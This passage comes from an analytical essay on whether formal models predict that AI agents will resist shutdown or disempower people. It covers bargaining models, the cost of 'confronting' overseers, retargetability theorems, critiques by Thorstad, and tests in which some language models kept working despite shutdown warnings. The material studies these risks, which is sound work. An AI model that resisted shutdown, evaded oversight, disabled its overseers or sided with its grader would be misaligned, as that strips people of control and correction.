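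People have two sources of leverage. The AI may lose output if they stop cooperating, and they may be able to impose costs on it if bargaining fails. Write θ for the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people, and γ for the costs they could impose, as a fraction of that full output. If people need a share x of all resources to live as well as before, the AI will accept such a deal only if

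x < (1 − θ) + γ

Suppose people need a fifth of the resources. If the AI could produce 70% of its output without them, their cooperation is worth 30%, which is enough reason to leave them that fifth as long as it also keeps them productive. If the AI could produce 90% without them, their cooperation is worth only 10%, and they would also have to be able to destroy more than 10% of its output. A threat of fixed size gets weaker as the AI grows, because destroying 10 units removes 20% of the output of a system that produces 50 but only 0.1% of the output of one that produces 10,000.

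In this model, people's power to hurt the AI protects them, while in Tarsney's discussion, their power to block an agent gives it a reason to disempower them. Both can be true, because the threat protects people as long as the AI can't remove it before they carry it out. If the AI can, the threat gives it more reason to attack early.

Mohseni accepts that an AI that doesn't need people might leave them alone. If it could get what it wants without taking anything they have, they would lose nothing if bargaining failed. But an AI with insatiable goals would want their resources, and it could deprive them of land, energy and materials without a war, by outbidding them. Mohseni's claim that the AI would have to be almost perfectly aligned with people assumes that its goals are insatiable and that its use for resources grows faster than technology reduces what people need, neither of which is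 a result of the model.

Another of Mohseni's results shows a limit to how much being useful protects people. If an AI can get the same input from several identical groups, they undercut each other until none gets more than it would have had without a deal. So the third condition depends on what the agent would lose by disempowering those particular people. A system that needs one power station crew out of ten has little reason to keep the goodwill of all ten. The crews would have much more leverage if they acted together.

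### How many agents would take the risk?

Tarsney leaves for future work the question of how likely a random agent is to seek power when it may well fail and failure would leave it worse off. He considers this the most interesting calculation. It requires exact assumptions about goals, but a simple case, also invented, gives some idea of the answer.

Suppose there are ten outcomes, with independent utilities drawn evenly from 0 to 1. While other agents are present, k of these outcomes are open and the rest are blocked. An attempt to remove the others succeeds with probability s and opens all ten. If it fails, the agent gets 0. The attempt is worthwhile if s times the utility of the best blocked outcome is greater than the utility of the best open one. This holds for a share of goals equal to

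sᵏ × (10 − k)/10

| Outcomes already open | Success is certain | 90% chance of success | 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% | 45% |
| 3 | 70% | 51% | 9% |
| 5 | 50% | 30% | 2% |

An agent that can reach only one outcome has little to lose, so it would often gamble for complete control. This fits Tarsney's view that absolute power is most tempting to agents that otherwise have very little. Few agents that can already reach half the outcomes would try to take complete control unless they were confident of success.

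The distribution of goals also matters a lot here. If each agent values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, an agent whose favourite is blocked should try to disempower others, however small its chance of success. With five outcomes open, half of all agents should try, instead of 2% at a success rate of 50%.

The agent might also be averse to seizing power, as Thorstad is to robbing a bank. Tarsney accepts that if some agents had strong aversions of this kind, no goal would be certain to attract every agent. But he thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it, so random agents might still seek power more often than not.

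### The price of ending a threat

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how much an agent would give up to end a recurring threat of shutdown. As in the earlier example of such a threat, the agent gets a reward of 1 per step and has a chance p of being shut down. Saklakov adds an option to "confront" people, which means paying a one-time cost C, missing one step's reward and then running for ever. Confronting them is better if

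C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The agent would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth of reward when the discount rate γ is 0.99 and the threat is 1%, but only about 3.7 steps' worth when γ is 0.9 and the threat is 10%.

Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds and that the agent loses nothing people had supplied. Both assumptions affect how much reward the agent would give up to confront people. The next table shows the effect of changing them for the agent with γ at 0.99 and a 1% threat. In these calculations, the agent loses C whether or not it succeeds, and gets no further reward if it fails.

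| Chance of success | Reward lost without people | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 48.75 |
| 80% | none | 28.95 |
| 100% | 30% | 19.05 |
| 80% | 30% | 5.19 |
| 70% | 30% | not worthwhile even if free |

People can lower an agent's chance of disempowering them by resisting. Bales points out that people could use the AI systems they still controlled and, if several systems were competing, might ally with some of them against an aggressor. People can also act first. Saklakov concludes that stable peace is impossible if the agent has nothing to lose by confronting people, because anyone who realised this would try to shut it down before it attacked.

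Citing Turner and colleagues, Saklakov also states that almost every goal would lead an agent to confront people. Their theorem doesn't support a claim that strong, because it doesn't imply that an agent must confront people to avoid shutdown. In Saklakov's model, the agent can avoid shutdown only through confrontation, which includes evading oversight as well as using force.

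## Do the results hold for goals that come from training?

Nearly all the agents discussed so far follow the best possible policy for goals that the modeller chose or drew at random. In practice, developers train their agents, often by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a high reward. A trained agent may be far from optimal, and its goals depend on how training went. Since 2022, researchers have tried to extend the shutdown theorems to trained agents.

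### Retargetable decision-makers

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter θ as input and then makes a choice. The parameter could be a reward function, but it could also be any other setting that affects the choice. Write p(A | θ) for the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in set A under setting θ. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if a single rearrangement φ of the settings satisfies the following condition for every θ:

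if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ(θ)) < p(B | φ(θ))

Whenever the procedure favours A, the rearrangement makes it favour B. By the same swapping argument as in the 2021 paper, at least as many settings then favour B as favour A. If there are n such rearrangements, and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B.

In their simplest example, Pac-Man can either die at once or survive to eat a cherry or an apple. The setting is a whole number from 1 to 6. The procedure picks death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the outcome from death to survival, so n is 5, and five of the six settings lead to survival. This procedure has no goal and works like the roll of a die. A procedure that always picks death is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

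The prediction that an agent will stay alive requires retargetability over outcomes, not just over actions. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts on a platform and has five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the other four were fatal. If the rewards were attached to the actions, climbing down would have the highest reward in only a fifth of the possible reassignments, so the player would usually die. If the rewards were attached to the places where the player could end up, most reassignments would favour climbing down, because the player can reach far more places by staying alive.

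When developers train an agent, the setting is the reward function they use, and retargetability is a property of the training process. An older algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no change of rewards could redirect it to another room. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. It might still train the player to stay in the first room if a key there earned more reward than the sword. Swapping the two rewards would then train the player to leave.

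Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, and that advanced methods would therefore produce power-seeking agents for most reward functions. They also speculate that such agents would take power from humanity if their goals were not aligned with human values. Their theorem could support this second claim only if the outcomes that require taking power from people outnumbered the rest, as they do in the version of the overseer example with thirty end states.

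### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) covers only goals that the agent could have learned. The paper's *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are both compatible with that training. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

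Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one of these goals, and that each is equally likely. They then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or do something else, and where it can't return to any state it visited in training. The argument has four steps:

1. The rewards of states that the agent never visited had no effect on its training. Swapping them therefore turns one training-compatible goal into another.
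2. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return again and again to some other states, called *recurrent states*. If it cares enough about the future, the discounted number of visits to such a state, V, is greater than 1.
3. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be greater than V times the reward of the recurrent state, or equal to it. After a swap of the two rewards, the recurrent state is better.
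4. Each recurrent state provides a different swap. With n of them, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

Suppose the robot vacuum can either switch off or park in an unfamiliar room for good, and its discount rate is 0.9. The discounted number of visits to the room is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If switching off is worth 12 and each visit to the room is worth 1, switching off is better, by 12 to 10. Swapping the two values makes parking in the room better, by 120 to 1. With four such rooms, at least 80% of training-compatible goals favour staying on, and with 99 rooms, at least 99% do.

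Counting the shutdown reward only once makes shutdown less attractive than it was in Turner and colleagues' model, where the agent collects it at every step. In the example with one room, if both rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown is best for only 5% of goals, compared with half if the agent kept collecting the shutdown reward. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. A robot that lost a point at every step it stayed on would do better to switch off.

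The first step also seems to need the assumption that the agent couldn't have reached the new states during training. If it could have, its training behaviour wouldn't have been optimal for a goal that gave one of those states an enormous reward, because an agent with that goal would have gone there.

The conclusion is only about shutdown. The model groups every action other than shutting down together, so hiding, bargaining and attacking all count as the same choice, and it doesn't measure what happens to people. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) also studies power-seeking through shutdown, on the grounds that nearly any power-seeking AI system would avoid being switched off. That may be a good reason to test whether an agent accepts shutdown, but it doesn't show that an agent that avoids shutdown seeks power over anyone.

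### Could the agent easily have had another goal?

Thorstad objects that we can learn little from permuted goals about how an actual agent will behave, because an agent pursues its own goal and not a rearrangement of it. He thinks the theorems are relevant only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the permuted goals.

He gives the example of meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him rob her, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have ended up with them swapped, even with a different upbringing. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. A crime now has the highest value in three quarters of the ways to assign these values to the actions, up from half, but he is hardly any more likely to commit one.

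Thorstad makes a similar objection to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all training-compatible goals are equally likely. Someone who finds an unattended albino snake could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. Even if they have never seen an albino snake, they have learned what theft is and will probably walk away. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn from features of situations, so one that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

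Experiments on simpler agents support the idea that features matter. Brown and Young (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) studied more than 100 training sequences, tested the agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive how the agents' goals carry over. This counts against equal odds, but it isn't entirely reassuring, because the salient feature may be the wrong one. In CoinRun, for example, the agent had learned to go to the end of the level rather than to the coin.

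Turner and Tadepalli could reply that their theorem counts the settings of a training process and doesn't describe a finished agent. Their sword-and-key example also already attaches rewards to features instead of individual states. This answers the objection that training teaches nothing about new states, but not the one that some settings are much more likely than others.

Krakovna and Kramar could reply that they don't need exactly equal odds. If each goal that favours shutdown is at most k times as likely as each of the n goals paired with it, then, leaving ties aside, the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of at least n/(n + k). With 99 recurrent states, this lower bound is 99% if k is 1, 91% if k is 10, and 9% if k is 1,000.

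For Thorstad and the old lady, k is presumably enormous. For an AI system facing shutdown, k depends on what the system learned about shutdown in training. Thorstad thinks a system could infer from related cases that it should honour shutdown requests, but he accepts that current training may include few such requests. By contrast, a great deal of human writing condemns harming people, so his objection seems stronger against the prediction that agents will harm people than against the prediction that they will try to keep running.

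### Reward is not necessarily the goal

Turner gave a more general warning in 2022, which Turner and Tadepalli summarise in a footnote. Training on reward changes a network and so affects its later behaviour, but it doesn't ensure that the network will try to get reward in new situations. For example, a robot vacuum trained to collect dust might learn to follow the skirting boards, where dust gathers. The optimal policy for its reward function might be to empty its bag onto the floor and collect the same dust again, but if the robot never tried this in training, it may never do it.

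So even if we know the reward function used to train an agent, a theorem about optimal policies may not predict what the agent will do. *The Veto Variable* accepts that this warning applies to the power-seeking theorems it cites, and says that Krakovna and Kramar's result still relies on an idealisation, with training-compatibility in place of optimality. Krakovna and Kramar cite the warning and respond by assuming that the agent learns some goal, which need not be the training reward. The warning applies less to Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, because it requires only that different reward functions lead to different behaviour.

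Training could still produce agents that reason about reward or power, if that reasoning helps in many tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

*Physics of RL* puts forward the hypothesis that more varied training makes reasoning about reward more likely to emerge, and illustrates it with a simple model. On each attempt at a task, the agent either reasons about how to get reward, with probability p, or relies on habits that it learned for that task. Then

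expected reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

where S is the average reward when it reasons about reward and L is the average when it uses its habits. Suppose S is 0.8 and L is 0.5. Training then makes reasoning about reward more common, but it also improves the habits. If p starts out tiny and there is only one environment, the habits may catch up before the reasoning spreads.

When an agent trains in many environments, its reasoning about reward can improve in all of them at once, while a habit helps only where the agent learned it. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more environments it needs to prevail over the habits. The model assumes that reasoning about reward transfers at least as well as the habits do, and that the two don't affect each other. Its author considers it a toy model but notes that much of the same analysis could apply to power-seeking as a means to other goals.

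A trait can also spread without being rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulation that varied the correlation between a trait and good actions while keeping the reward function the same. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, although the reward function never included the trait.

This kind of selection gives a reason to expect power-seeking that doesn't depend on counting goals. But it probably favours staying on more than controlling people. An agent has to keep running to finish almost any training task, whereas few tasks are likely to include someone the agent would benefit from disempowering.

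An agent that seeks reward doesn't necessarily make long-term plans either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward in the current episode, and says other motivations are at least as plausible. An agent that cared only about the current episode would gain nothing by running after it ended, although it might interfere with whoever was grading it.

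The evidence from language models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that as a model went through reinforcement learning, it sided more with what it believed its grader wanted. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect. Two models may respond differently to similar training because what a model learns can depend on the strategies it starts with, as *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates.

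### What regard for people would change

Suppose training gives an agent some regard for people, so it values outcomes that harm them less. In the version of the overseer example with thirty harmful end states, accepting shutdown leads to one end state, slipping away leads to ten, and disabling the overseers leads to those thirty. The agent values each end state at a random number between 0 and 1, minus a penalty for the thirty harmful ones.

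| Penalty for harm | Shutdown is best | Slipping away is best | Disabling is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 24% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 71% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 86% | 6% |
| 1 | 9% | 91% | 0% |

A penalty of only 0.2 removes most of the reason to disable the overseers, but nearly all the agents that would have disabled them now escape instead. Even with the largest penalty, 91% of goals still favour avoiding shutdown, because the penalty makes harming people worse without making shutdown better. Training can therefore stop shutdown avoidance from leading to disempowerment while leaving shutdown avoidance almost as common as before.

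This requires a fairly harmless way of avoiding shutdown. If the agent could not slip away, 30/31 of goals would favour disabling the overseers when there was no penalty, and all of them would favour shutdown when the penalty was 1. Thorstad argues that even a superintelligent agent whose moral learning was far from perfect would conclude that eliminating itself was better than disempowering humanity. If those were its only options, the same regard for people would keep it from either disempowering them or resisting shutdown.

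The kind of regard an agent has for people also matters. An agent that respects people's wishes would have a reason not to evade shutdown after they had asked it to stop, while one that cares only about their welfare might have an extra reason to keep running. For example, a medical research system might resist shutdown for its patients' sake. If its training penalised injuring people but not overruling them, it might also take over their decisions for their own good. In Bales's terms, people could then be disenfranchised without being incapacitated.

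The penalty also has to be large enough. Thorstad describes two ways it could be too small. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the agent gives far too little weight to some kinds of human disempowerment. In *rapid swamping*, it values some other goal so highly that achievable gains outweigh the harm. He doubts that ordinary training errors would be this severe. In one known case, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests, but it was a very simple system. He expects broader training to make such errors rarer, as it does in people.

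Current tests of language models measure whether they resist shutdown, not whether they disempower people. In Schlatter and colleagues' experiment, which Thorstad discusses, some models kept solving maths problems despite a shutdown warning, but they had no person to control and no resources to seize. When the experimenters told them to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions also explained how to let the shutdown happen. They stopped too when told that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. This suggests that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions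 and from the models trying to finish their task.

Developers can also train agents to be indifferent to shutdown without giving them any regard for people. Thorstad describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which an agent collects coins on a small grid and can press a button to lengthen the game, in one example from two steps to five. Ordinary training often teaches the agent to press the button, since more time means more coins. Cullen and colleagues used a reward that taught agents to choose shorter and longer games about equally often, while still collecting nearly as many coins as each length allowed. Thorstad objects that such agents give up coins they could have collected. They also have no reason to treat anyone else on the grid well, so an agent would have as much reason as before to push aside a bystander who stood between it and a coin.
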